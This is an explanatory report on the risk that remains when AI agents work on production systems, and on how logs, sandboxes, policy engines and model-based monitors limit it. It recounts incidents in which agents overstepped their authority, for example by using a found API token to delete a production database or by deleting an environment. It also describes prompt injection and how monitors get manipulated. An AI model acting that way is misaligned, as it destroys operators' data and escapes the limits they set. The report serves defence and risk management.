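# Residual risks of supervisory tools for AI agents with access to production systems

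## AI agents on live systems, supervisory software and residual risk

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by calling software tools. Organisations now let agents work on production systems, which are the live databases, servers and applications that users or business processes depend on. They buy or build supervisory tools, which are software outside the agent that records, checks, restricts or stops its actions. These tools make accidents rarer and less severe but do not rule them out. The risk that remains after an organisation has applied all its controls is called residual risk.

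The operator ("deployer" in EU law) is the organisation that runs the agent on its own systems, so if the agent deletes a customer table, that table belongs to the operator. A vendor is a company that supplies the model, the agent or the supervisory tool, and one operator may depend on several vendors.

### From answers to actions

Researchers have not agreed on what counts as an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's models, defines an agent as an AI system equipped with tools that let it take actions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, distinguishes agents from generative AI, which produces text or images for a person to use. It describes an agent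 as a system that takes a goal, which may be as loose as "minimise downtime for this server", and plans and acts on it without continuous human intervention.

AI agents act through tool calls. A language model only produces text, but some of that text can be a tool call, which is a request for other software to do something such as run a query, delete a file or send a message. Ordinary software carries out the request, using whatever credentials the operator has given the agent, and returns the result. The model takes the result as input and generates the next call. A supervisory tool can sit between the request and its execution.

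An AI agent with access to a database can damage it directly, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer does no damage until someone acts on it, and that person may notice the error first. An agent can also do the damage quickly. In April 2026, a coding agent wiped a company's database, which took nine seconds according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026).

Whether the damage lasts depends more on the surrounding systems, such as backups, than on the agent. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Anthropic's Claude to update page numbers in old lecture notes and came back from lunch to find a syllabus and a year of notes gone. He lost nothing permanently because Dropbox still held copies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Antipov (2026), in *«База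 данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reported that another agent destroyed a developer's live database after mistaking it for the test one, and that backups restored only part of the data.

The Swedish reality show *The Challenge Sverige* lost its finished edit from a server and moved its premiere from November to 2027. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* cites unnamed sources who blame an agent. The broadcaster's programme director blamed human factors and a failed backup system, but did not entirely rule out AI. Nobody disputes that the backup failed, which turned a deletion into months of re-editing.

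Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' software had made through its public interface and had Claude classify them. About 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and 80% of all the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. These percentages are reassuring, but 0.8% of the sample is still roughly 8,000 calls, and the percentages alone don't show whether the safeguards covered them. The data also come from a single provider, and some of the riskier calls were probably tests.

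### What supervisory software can do

Supervisory software has four things it can do about an agent's actions:

- Record. A log keeps every query the agent issued, with the time and the result.
- Alert. An engineer gets a message when an agent that normally reads one table starts reading all of them.
- Refuse. A deployment fails a preliminary check, the agent tries again with the check switched off, and the software blocks the second attempt.
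- Stop. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the software halts the agent and turns to a person.

The examples of refusing and stopping come from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 engineering account. Claude Code is the company's coding agent. In auto mode, a model-based monitor replaces the person who would otherwise approve the agent's actions. The monitor is an AI model that judges whether another agent's actions look harmful or out of scope. Other products use a policy engine, which allows or blocks each tool call by fixed rules, or a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and processes the agent can reach. Willison (2026) noted in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that Anthropic was making auto mode the default for new sessions on most plans from 14 August.

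A refusal takes effect without human intervention, but records and alerts do nothing until a person or program responds to them. If a deletion takes nine seconds and an alert arrives after two, a person has seven seconds to read it, understand it and cut off the agent's access, which is not realistic. A program that revokes the agent's credentials as soon as the alert arrives might be fast enough. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that agents can outpace human monitoring and that their logs tend to be huge, repetitive and loosely structured, so even a reader with plenty of time may struggle to find the relevant entry.

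Monitoring "primarily supports detection and escalation rather than direct risk reduction", according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a survey published in April. Its effect depends on whether the signals reliably trigger a timely intervention, such as human review, tighter access or a rollback to an earlier state. The survey is mainly about developers of the most capable models, but the point applies equally to a firm monitoring one agent on one database. Ziosi and colleagues add that signals can go stale as models and users change, causing the monitor to trigger the wrong response.

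### Oversight and control

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025), a paper on terminology, makes the same distinction. It uses "supervision" for the whole field and divides it into control and oversight. Control aims to prevent failures and acts before or during operation, at the level of engineering and day-to-day management. Oversight either reviews what has already happened or operates at the level of policy and governance. It works by detecting failures, repairing them or giving people reasons to avoid future ones.

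On this definition, refusing a tool call is control, and so is stopping an agent, at least over actions it has not yet taken. Logs and alerts are oversight, and an alert can prevent harm only when a control is available to act on it. Manheim and Homewood state the general rule that preventive oversight ultimately requires control. In product terminology, an inline control is a check that a tool call must pass before it runs, while after-the-fact monitoring checks recorded actions once the agent has carried them out.

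The border between control and later checking depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a factory line with a quality inspector, which one can describe as a line plus a later check or as a single system with a control inside it. The same is true of an engineer who reviews an agent's proposed database change, since her review comes after the agent drafts the change but before it reaches the database. Management has to choose a description, and Manheim and Homewood want that choice documented, along with what the method should achieve.

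Control requires either limits defined in advance or a person who can judge in real time. Oversight requires the ability to detect a failure, and undoing the harm also requires speed and a reversible action. Banks can tolerate catching some fraud late because they can reverse the transfer. Similarly, after-the-fact monitoring may be enough for an agent that edits files under version control, but it is close to useless as the only safeguard on an agent that can delete a database with no separate backup.

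Manheim and Homewood criticize regulations and standards for blurring the two words. Vendors have an incentive to blur them too, so an operator who buys "oversight" should find out which of the four functions the product performs. Manheim and Homewood also hold that developers and operators must argue, for each risk, that the chosen method is sufficient, and that pointing to a human in the loop does not prove this. For some deployments, they think no available method will be sufficient.

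### Residual risk

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) sets out the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, a method for listing an agent's risks and matching technical controls to them. Khoo and Foo work at GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency. Khoo, Foo and Lee define residual risk as "the remaining risk after controls have been applied" and expect it to be significant even where an organisation has several controls in place. Under the framework, the organisation has to add measures, technical or otherwise, until the residual risk is acceptable.

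One common source of residual risk is weakness in the controls themselves. For example, a filter trained on past attacks may miss a new one. The usual measure of this weakness in a monitor is its detection rate, the share of the harmful actions it examines that it flags. The harmful actions it fails to flag are residual risk. A monitor set to flag more actions tends to catch more harmful ones, but its false alarm rate, the share of the harmless actions it examines that it flags, tends to rise too, and people soon stop reading alarms that are mostly false.

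The other source of risk is the combination of capabilities. Access to customer records and the ability to send email are each tolerable alone, but an agent with both can send the records to a stranger, and a check that evaluates each capability separately may pass both steps. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also note that agents may chain tools in unanticipated sequences, turning a minor error into a major one.

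Residual risk also includes the risks that the framework does not require an organisation to treat. The organisation scores each risk from one to five for impact and for likelihood, sets a threshold for each, and has to treat only the risks that reach both thresholds. In a worked example, a hypothetical research agent has 38 applicable risks, of which 10 reach the thresholds and lead to 17 controls. The other 28 remain, and the organisation should recognise that it has decided to accept them. It would usually do this through risk acceptance, in which a named person records a decision to proceed with a stated residual risk.

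A second example, a coding agent, shows how much such scores depend on the setting. Khoo and colleagues give the risk of deleting database tables three out of five for impact because the agent deploys only to a test environment. That score would be wrong if the same agent had access to a production database. Both examples are invented, and Khoo and colleagues leave checking the listed risks and controls against evidence to future work.

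### Three sources of harm

Harm can start with the agent's own mistake. Anthropic describes the typical case as an agent that misunderstands its blast radius (everything it could damage with the access it holds), for example by treating a shared resource as a test copy. Antipov's report describes a mistake of this kind, in which live and test databases were confused.

It can also start with an agent that understands the task and pursues it beyond its authority. In cases from Anthropic's internal log, agents have tried to run migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a production database and have uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. By Tom's Hardware's account, the nine-second deletion was another such case, in which the agent deleted a storage volume to get past an obstacle. These cases are hard to catch because the action looks like reasonable problem-solving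 and has no hostile reasoning behind it.

An agent's authority, which is what the user has approved, can differ from its access, which is what its credentials permit. Sergei Zhitinsky, founder of Git in Sky, says in РИАМО's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома* that a prohibition that exists only in the conversation with the model restricts nothing technically. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent should therefore have only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it.

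An outsider can also manipulate the agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads so that it follows them as if they came from its user. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a phishing email that gets an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Attackers can adapt and try again, so a low failure rate in ordinary use is little evidence of how well the agent will resist attacks.

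Other lists are longer. Khoo and colleagues add malfunctioning tools, and Anthropic adds a misaligned model that pursues a goal of its own, though it said in March 2026 that it did not see this in practice. To the operator, that last case would look like an agent exceeding its authority, and blocking the action is the first defence in either case. The categories also overlap. When a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches" and it deletes the shared copies of the code as well as the local ones, the deletion could be called a misreading or an excess of initiative. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ: clearer separation of test and live systems for mistakes, narrower permissions for overreach, and limits on untrusted material for injection.

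Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused harm with no attacker involved. Cyera sells security software for AI agents, so it has an interest in the number. A second-hand summary in РИАМО says the researchers reviewed 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, found 344 incidents at companies, and confirmed real damage in 137, of which 65 involved deleted data. The summary does not explain how the 137 relate to the 188. The count is evidence of what goes wrong, but it can't be used to estimate how often, because public reports don't show how many agents were running without incident.

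### What is left, and with whom

In auto mode, Anthropic writes the fixed part of the monitor's instructions, including how to judge an action's real effect and how to interpret the user's consent. The operator can specify which systems are trusted, which kinds of action to block and which exceptions to allow. Anthropic openly leaves the remaining risk to the operator. It tells users to stay aware of that risk and to use judgment about which tasks and environments they run autonomously, and it says the feature does not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

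The six agencies go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly. Followed strictly, this advice would keep agents out of many of the production systems where they already work. An operator that goes ahead anyway needs to know what risk remains after supervision and who bears it. Finding out means listing what the agent can reach, placing the supervisory tools, measuring what they miss and being realistic about what people can approve in time. It also calls for an independent security review of the agent and its controls by people who neither built nor sell them and are not responsible for the launch. Staged access, which extends the agent's authority as evidence from each stage comes in, limits the damage a failure can do while the operator learns. Contracts and law may shift part of the cost of a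 failure to a vendor or an insurer, but they do not undo damage such as the deletion of a database.

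## Listing what the agent can reach and what damage it could do

Before an operator can tell what its supervisory tools miss, it has to know what the agent could do without them. That takes an inventory of the agent's access, which the operator can draw up and use in five steps:

1. List every credential, tool, data store and network route the agent can use, including any it inherits from a person or a machine.
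2. Sort the actions this access permits by how much damage they could do and whether the operator could undo them.
3. Remove access that the task does not need.
4. Choose how far the agent may act without a person.
5. Ask whether an ordinary script, or no automation at all, would do the job.

Asking first whether a script could do the job instead of the agent could save the rest of the work, but the operator often can't tell until they see how much access the agent would need.

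OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for heads of security, defines three measures. The reachable surface covers every system and data store the agent can access, everything it can do there and everywhere it can send data. The effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible with controls in place. The maximum completed effect is the worst outcome the agent can produce before another independent decision is required. For example, an agent might read customer cases and draft replies that a person must approve. It cannot send a bad reply on its own, but it has still read the sensitive records, which may leak by another permitted path.

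### What belongs on the list

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six agencies behind the joint guidance, published interim advice on agents on 20 August 2026. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the advice includes four kinds of credentials in an agent's potential blast radius: API keys, which programs use to identify themselves to a service; OAuth grants, by which a user lets an application act for them; SSH keys, which open remote sessions on servers; and sessions that are already logged in. Logged-in sessions are easy to overlook because no credential file on the machine would reveal them. If an engineer has opened an administration page in a browser that an agent controls, the agent can do whatever that page allows.

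OpenAI recommends recording each tool's owner, its expected effect and the agents allowed to use it. An entry such as "has access to ticketing" is too coarse, because a connection to a ticketing system may let an agent search tickets, change them, send messages outside the company and administer the system itself. Entries also go out of date, because an update may add a write action to a read-only connector even if the operator has changed nothing.

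Data stores include backups and logs as well as the main database. Network routes determine which services the agent can use a credential against and where it can send data. The operator should also read the entries together to catch harmful combinations, such as access to both customer records and email.

### The PocketOS deletion

The nine-second deletion of April 2026 shows what a list written from memory would leave out. It happened at PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* gives the date as 24 April. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a test copy of its systems.

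*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes the rest of the incident. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's database. It found an API token in a file unrelated to its task and used it to delete the volume, which held the production database.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token was long-lived and had the widest scope Railway issues, covering everything in the customer's account.

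Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a safer token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens, tied to a workspace, a project or a single environment, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because the tokens Abdelwahab describes are limited in where they work, and he does not claim that they are limited in what they can do there. A token created to manage the production project's domains might therefore still have been able to delete that project's data.

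Four things made the loss possible:

- The agent could read a file containing a credential it did not need.
- The credential worked far beyond the purpose Crane had in mind.
- Railway's programming interface carried out the deletion at once, although its dashboard delayed the same action by 48 hours.
- The volume's backups disappeared with it.

PocketOS could have found the first two by searching the agent's machine for credentials and checking what each one permitted. Railway would have had to provide the delay. Railway also designed the backups, but it documented that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, in a line Crane himself quotes. An inventory should therefore record what each credential permits, regardless of its intended use, and where each backup is stored.

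Crane restored a copy that was three months old. His customers had no record of the people arriving to collect cars, so he helped them rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. It later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to its API. A prudent operator would treat a deletion as irreversible unless it has a separate backup and has tested restoring from it.

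### Inherited access and the Kiro outage

An agent can also be given too much access, without finding a stray token. Press reports linked Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, to a December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. TechRadar's *AI agents can only be trusted as Junior Engineers* reports about 13 hours of downtime.

PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* relays a Financial Times story in which four sources blamed two recent outages on engineers who had let the Kiro coding tool make changes without oversight. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the newspaper reported that in the December case Kiro chose to delete an environment and create it again. Significant changes normally needed approval from several people, according to Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames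 Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon’s AWS*, but Kiro had inherited the permissions of the engineer overseeing it, which were wider than intended, and the approval step never triggered.

Amazon rejected this account in a public reply and blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on). It said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. According to Gizmodo, the company also told the Financial Times that this was "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". The disruption affected one service, which customers use to track their AWS spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. Amazon called the claim of a second event affecting AWS entirely false. It still introduced mandatory peer review for production access.

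Outsiders cannot settle how much of the blame belongs to Kiro, because the newspaper's sources are unnamed and Amazon has a product to defend. An inventory does not depend on settling this, since both sides agree that the permissions were too wide. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have done the same damage, but the risk was not necessarily the same. Companies often give engineers broad permissions and trust them to use only a small part, and an agent with the same permissions may not show that restraint.

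The agent's inventory entry should include everything the person who starts the agent can do, unless the agent runs under its own identity.

### Five categories of risk

After listing what an agent can reach, an operator still needs to work out what could go wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies divide the risks of agents into five categories and give an invented scenario for each. An operator can check its own list against them.

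**Privilege.** A company lets an agent approve procurement and correspond with suppliers. To reduce friction, it gives the agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only at launch. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone with little authority tricks a trusted program into using its greater authority on their behalf.

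In this scenario the logs look legitimate because every entry is accurate. The procurement agent did approve the payment, under its own identity and with a valid permission. But no legitimate request lay behind the approval, and an ordinary access log would not show that. Monitoring for unusual behaviour may also raise no alert, since the agent normally approves payments. OpenAI advises keeping evidence that connects the person or system that started the work to the agent, the task, the action and its effect. An investigator could use that evidence to look for payments with no genuine purchase request behind them.

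**Design and configuration.** A company adds a third-party scheduling component to a support agent that looks up customers' accounts. It doesn't properly review the component's privileges, and the system checks permissions only at start-up. When an attacker compromises the component, the agent continues to rely on the old approvals. Poor separation between systems then lets the attacker reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. The permissions might have been reasonable when someone checked them, but they can become unsafe later, so the agencies want a fresh check for each request.

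**Behaviour.** A company gives a patching agent write access across its devices' file systems so that it can install updates. A malicious insider from outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. The agencies classify this as a behaviour risk, but the remedy is mostly to limit access. An agent that installs patches doesn't need to delete firewall logs, and the agencies recommend preventing agents from writing to logs at all. They also describe a case in which no one acts maliciously, but an agent told to maximise a system's uptime switches off security updates to avoid restarts.

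When several agents plan, retrieve information and carry out tasks for one another, a small flaw in their coordination can make them replan repeatedly until the system runs short of resources. One agent can also accept another's false outputs as fact. If an agent then picks a malicious or badly configured outside tool, that tool can compromise a second agent and expose sensitive data. No single inventory entry would reveal this chain of failures, so the inventory needs to record which agents accept instructions or data from which others.

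When a chain of agents wrongly approves a payment, fragmented logs can make it hard to tell which agent or design choice caused the error. The remedy at the inventory stage is to list a named owner for each agent and each permission.

### Sorting actions by reversibility and damage

The agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Likelihood is the least reliable of these before launch, because the operator has no record to estimate it from. Most engineers would probably have put a very low figure on the chance that an agent working in a test environment would delete the production database. Under the two thresholds that Khoo and colleagues use, a low likelihood could remove such a deletion from the list altogether. It seems safer to sort by damage and reversibility first and use likelihood only to rank what remains.

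Reading data does not change it, but OpenAI points out that disclosure cannot always be undone, so the operator should separate reads of sensitive data from other reads. OpenAI also recommends asking which outcomes would be costly, regulated or hard to detect afterwards. Detection matters because many actions can be undone only for a limited time. Deleted files, for example, may stay in a recycle bin for 30 days, so someone has to notice the deletion within that time to restore them from there.

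The NCSC has taken a similar approach to automating security work. It offers a way to estimate an action's risk so that organisations can automate the least risky ones, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. These are often tasks that advise a person without directly affecting a system. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, cautions that proving a "low risk" action really is low risk still needs research. The operator's own risk labels deserve the same caution, especially any it has not tested.

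### Removing access and choosing autonomy

Operators can remove anything on the list that the task does not need, and this is usually the easiest control to apply. Removing an agent's permission to delete through a given route prevents deletions there that a monitor might miss. For the access that remains, the agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job is complete, and extra privileges that are granted only for the sub-task that requires them and withdrawn immediately afterwards. A token like the one at PocketOS would have been far less dangerous if it had expired on the day Crane finished changing his domains.

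The NCSC's August advice puts the choice of how much autonomy to give an agent ahead of the technical controls. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, describes a range from agents that only make suggestions, through agents that act with a person approving each step, to agents that act alone. The NCSC's terms are human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop. The more freedom an agent has, the more damage a mistake or compromise can do, and the stronger the controls need to be.

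The operator also decides at this point how much risk it will accept. According to the summary of the advice in Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, the operator should then find out what safeguards the model already has and add its own wherever the consequences of failure would exceed that limit.

Mascellino reports that the NCSC warns against relying solely on safeguards built into the model or the agent's software, because these can be bypassed or prove too weak for riskier settings. In one example, PocketOS, Crane says his project's rules and Cursor's own instructions both told the agent not to run destructive commands unless a user asked for them. Like Zhitinsky, he concludes that such instructions don't enforce anything, and he wants the limits built into the token system and the services the agent calls. Crane was a customer harmed by the incident, which may bias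 his account, but the vendor's remedy, a delay built into the interface, is consistent with his conclusion.

Each agent should also have its own identity, with credentials limited to its task and short-lived where possible. If Kiro had had its own narrow role, it would not have inherited the engineer's excess permissions. Separate identities also help people reading the logs tell the agent's actions from those of the engineer who started it. The NCSC prefers to deny network connections by default and allow only those the task requires.

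The NCSC says formal guidance will replace this provisional advice. It also wants organisations to reassess regularly whether an agent's autonomy still suits their tolerance for risk. Operators can do this at each step of the agencies' gradual approach to deployment, which starts with small, well-defined tasks.

### Whether a script would do

The joint guidance advises organisations to consider the full range of solutions for a repetitive task, including dropping the task if it has little value. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC also tells organisations in a shorter companion document to ask whether a given use really needs AI, and considers an agent not ready for deployment if they cannot understand, monitor or contain it.

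OpenAI compares an employee, conventional software and an agent processing invoices. All three can handle an approved invoice. When a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, the employee recognises that renewal is a new commitment and refers it to someone else, while the conventional software stops because its rules do not cover the case. The agent may infer that renewal would help it process invoices and try to pay. The supplier and the amount may both be permitted, but nobody authorised the agent to enter into a contract.

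Conventional software is predictable in this way, but it stops often, and someone has to spend time dealing with each stop. It can also do great damage if its rules are wrong. But an engineer can read those rules beforehand, and the software will not use a credential it finds in ways the rules don't specify. Where the inputs have a fixed form and the correct response never varies, an agent adds risk for little benefit. An agent is easier to justify when the work involves messy text or judgments that nobody has managed to write down as rules.

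### An example: the order-database agent

A hypothetical online shop uses an agent to maintain its order database. The agent answers staff questions about orders and stock, corrects faulty records and handles customers' requests to erase their data. On a typical day it makes 1,000 tool calls. Of these, 950 read data, 48 make changes the shop can reverse and 2 permanently delete data.

The shop first ran the agent under the database administrator's login because that was quickest. The shop's table of actions therefore includes several that this login allowed but the agent has never taken.

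| Action | Calls a day | Can the shop undo it? | Worst plausible damage | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read order and stock records | 800 | Nothing to undo | Heavy queries slow the shop down | Keep; the agent acts alone |
| Read customers' names and addresses | 150 | Not once the data has leaked | The customer list becomes public | Limit to customers in the current task |
| Correct an order's status or address | 40 | Yes, from the change history | Parcels go to the wrong people | Keep; the agent acts alone |
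| Merge duplicate orders | 8 | Yes, from the change history | Customers don't get their goods | Keep; the agent acts alone |
| Erase a customer's record and its backup copies | 2 | No | The wrong customers' records disappear | One customer per call; a person approves |
| Delete a table or the whole database | 0 | Only from a separate, tested backup | The shop stops trading | Remove the permission |
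| Delete backups or change their schedule | 0 | No | Other mistakes become permanent | Remove the permission |
| Send data to an outside address | 0 | No | Customer data leaves the shop | Block the network route |

The three rows with no calls include some of the worst possible damage, and a week of activity logs would not have revealed any of them. The agent has this access because it uses the administrator's login. The shop can remove it by replacing that login with an account limited to the actions in the first five rows and by blocking outbound connections the agent does not need.

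An address change among the 48 reversible changes can be fully undone only before the parcel leaves the warehouse, which may be the same afternoon. After that, the change history can still restore the correct address in the database, but it cannot bring back the parcel.

Only the two erasures remain in the irreversible column. They are 0.2% of the calls but add up to 730 a year. The shop receives erasure requests by email, often from an address that does not match the account, and some customers have three accounts under different spellings of their name. It needs an agent to work out which records belong to the person, and this is also the step the agent is most likely to get wrong. If requests arrived on a form with a customer number, a script could perform the erasures.

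## Choosing supervisory tools and placing them in the path of an action

About twice a day, the shop's order-database agent permanently erases a customer's record and its backups. Supervisory tools can act at several points after the model proposes an erasure and before the data is lost, and they have different information at each point.

### The path of one erasure

Suppose a customer called Anna Berg emails the shop and asks it to delete her data. The agent searches the database and finds two people of that name, customers 48213 and 51907. The email came from the address on account 48213, but the model proposes erasing 51907. The proposal then goes through these steps:

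1. The model usually runs on a different machine from the agent's program, so its reply crosses a network. A hardware watchdog, which is monitoring software on a separate processor, can inspect the reply there.
2. The agent's program reads the tool call out of the reply and sends it towards the database. The program runs in a sandbox that permits this connection and blocks most others.
3. A policy engine compares the call with its rules.
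4. A model-based monitor reads the email, the search results and the proposed call, and judges whether the call makes sense.
5. A person approves or rejects the erasure.
6. A credential broker issues a short-lived login for this job. The broker is software that holds the real credentials so that the agent does not have to.
7. The database erases the record, and a log stores the call and its result.
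8. After-the-fact monitoring examines the log minutes or hours later.

An operator need not use all eight tools, and some products combine several of them.

| Tool | Works from | Can stop | Delay | Cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware watchdog | Network traffic and parts of the server's memory | The agent's connections, or the whole agent | Little, unless it consults an AI model | Whether a permitted action is the right one |
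| Sandbox | Files, processes and connections | Anything outside the permitted ones | Very little | The purpose of a permitted connection |
| Policy engine | The tool, its arguments and the agent's identity | Any call its rules do not permit | Very little | Which Anna Berg wrote the email |
| Model-based monitor | The text of the task and the call | A call that looks wrong in context | One more model response | Facts missing from the text |
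| Approval step | Whatever the screen shows | The call | Minutes to hours | Anything the screen leaves out |
| Credential broker | The agent's identity and the system it wants to use | Access to that system | Very little | What the agent does while the login is valid |
| Log | Calls and results | Nothing | Very little | Whether a recorded call was right |
| After-the-fact monitoring | The log | Later calls, if it can cut off access | None | Anything the log omits |

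Most of these tools would let the wrong erasure through. The sandbox, the policy engine and the credential broker apply fixed rules about whether the agent may erase a customer. Because the agent has permission to erase either account, those rules cannot distinguish the right deletion from the wrong one. The model-based monitor and the person could notice that the email came from the other Anna Berg's address if they can see the email and both accounts.

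The shop can turn some of this context into a rule. If the policy engine also receives the sender's address, it can block any erasure request whose address does not match the account. But the shop's customers often write from a different address, so the rule would block many legitimate requests, and an employee would have to deal with each one.

A model-based monitor can weigh evidence that nobody thought to write a rule for, but it sometimes misjudges. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) adds that such monitors take time and money, and that somebody has to govern them too. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that manipulation routinely defeats AI models used as judges, and recommends access controls, sandboxing, limits on outgoing connections and better handling of secrets. A model-based monitor therefore seems best placed behind fixed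 limits, where it examines only calls that the policy engine has already permitted.

Brokers limit what a misbehaving agent can do with its credentials. On AWS, the permissions of an agent's main role apply to everything the agent does, but the agent can request separate temporary credentials with narrower permissions for each tool. This helps only if the main role is narrow too, because the agent still holds that role.

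After-the-fact monitoring would find the wrong erasure too late to undo it, since the backup copies disappear with the record. The shop could fix this by delaying each erasure by 48 hours, as Railway now does with volume deletions. An employee or a program could then check the pending erasures against the original emails once a day, and the shop could cancel any mistakes.

### Refusing by default

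In September 2026, security specialists at AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, published guidance for companies that run or are building agents. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*, they consider default-deny at the tool call the most critical design pattern for securing agents. Under default-deny, a policy engine refuses every call that no rule explicitly permits.

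The shop would write permits for the five actions it decided to keep. It would not have to think of forbidding the agent to rename a table or create a new administrator, because no permit would cover those actions. A list of forbidden actions would protect the shop only against accidents its engineers had anticipated.

A policy engine checks only the calls that pass through it. The PocketOS agent used a token it had found to send a delete request to Railway, and an engine placed in front of the agent's approved tools might not have checked that request. A sandbox that blocked the agent's connection to Railway would have stopped it. Default-deny therefore has to apply to network connections as well as to tools.

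Operators can also undo default-deny without noticing. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors*, a repost of AWS material, gives an insurance example in which policyholders may see their own claims but not a summary of everyone's. The policy engine denies everything by default, but the first rule in the example lets every authenticated user call every tool, and a second rule blocks policyholders from the summary. This protects the summary, but any tool the insurer adds later will be open to every authenticated user until someone writes a rule against it. An operator that has bought a default-deny product should read the rules that grant access, starting with the broadest.

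The guidance also warns against giving one agent access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally together, which is another reason for the shop to block its agent from reaching outside addresses.

Default-deny does not prevent misuse of a permitted action, such as fifty erasures in an afternoon. Detecting such misuse requires some idea of what is normal, and detection software built to model human users is poorly suited to agents. It may flag an AI coding tool for launching many processes, which is normal for such a tool. Specialists at AWS and SANS therefore advise companies to start with their highest-risk agents and collect at least 30 days of baseline data before tuning the detection rules. Help Net Security points out that those agents are already running while the data are collected.

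A month at the shop includes about 30,000 tool calls but only 60 erasures, which is little data for deciding what a normal erasure looks like. Any wrong erasures that nobody notices that month go into the baseline as normal behaviour. Marín and Chaudhary also note that a model update can change an agent's behaviour without a change to its code, so the shop may need a new baseline after each update.

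Default-deny and rough limits both work from the first day. The guidance recommends circuit breakers, which suspend an agent when it crosses a threshold, without waiting for a person to confirm. A shop that expects two erasures a day can set a circuit breaker at ten without first collecting a month of data.

### RATION and limits that accumulate

Many policy engines judge each call without any memory of earlier ones. Marín and Chaudhary give the example of a $4,800 transfer, which is normal once but looks like fraud when an agent sends five in a row to the same destination. They propose a framework that estimates such hidden risks and permits an action only when the evidence that the agent is working properly outweighs them by a margin. They have built the software but leave measuring its performance to later work.

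*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, October 2026) describes and reports measurements of a system that measures several risks as a task proceeds and compares the running total of each with a limit. The paper comes from the AI company Perplexity and two American universities. Its premise goes back to a 2004 report in which JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, proposed building an acceptable level of risk into decisions about access.

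Before the task starts, an AI model called the Provisioner reads the user's request, assigns it to a category of task and turns any limits stated in the request into rules. Ordinary software, called the Risk Monitor, then checks every tool call before it runs. The monitor applies five kinds of rule, of which the first three are explicit, meaning that they come from the request, and the other two are implicit and come from records of similar tasks:

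- A value constraint fixes what an argument may be, such as the recipient of an email.
- A per-action limit caps one call, for instance at $200 per transfer.
- A total limit caps a sum or count over the whole task, such as three emails.
- A tool allow-list contains the tools that the agent used in past tasks of the same category.
- Behavioural thresholds apply to the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change data or contact a third party, and the amount of text the model processes.

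By default, each behavioural threshold is the 95th percentile of past runs without attacks, or the highest value on record if fewer than 20 runs are available. Du and colleagues also studied made-up requests as a substitute for operators with no past runs.

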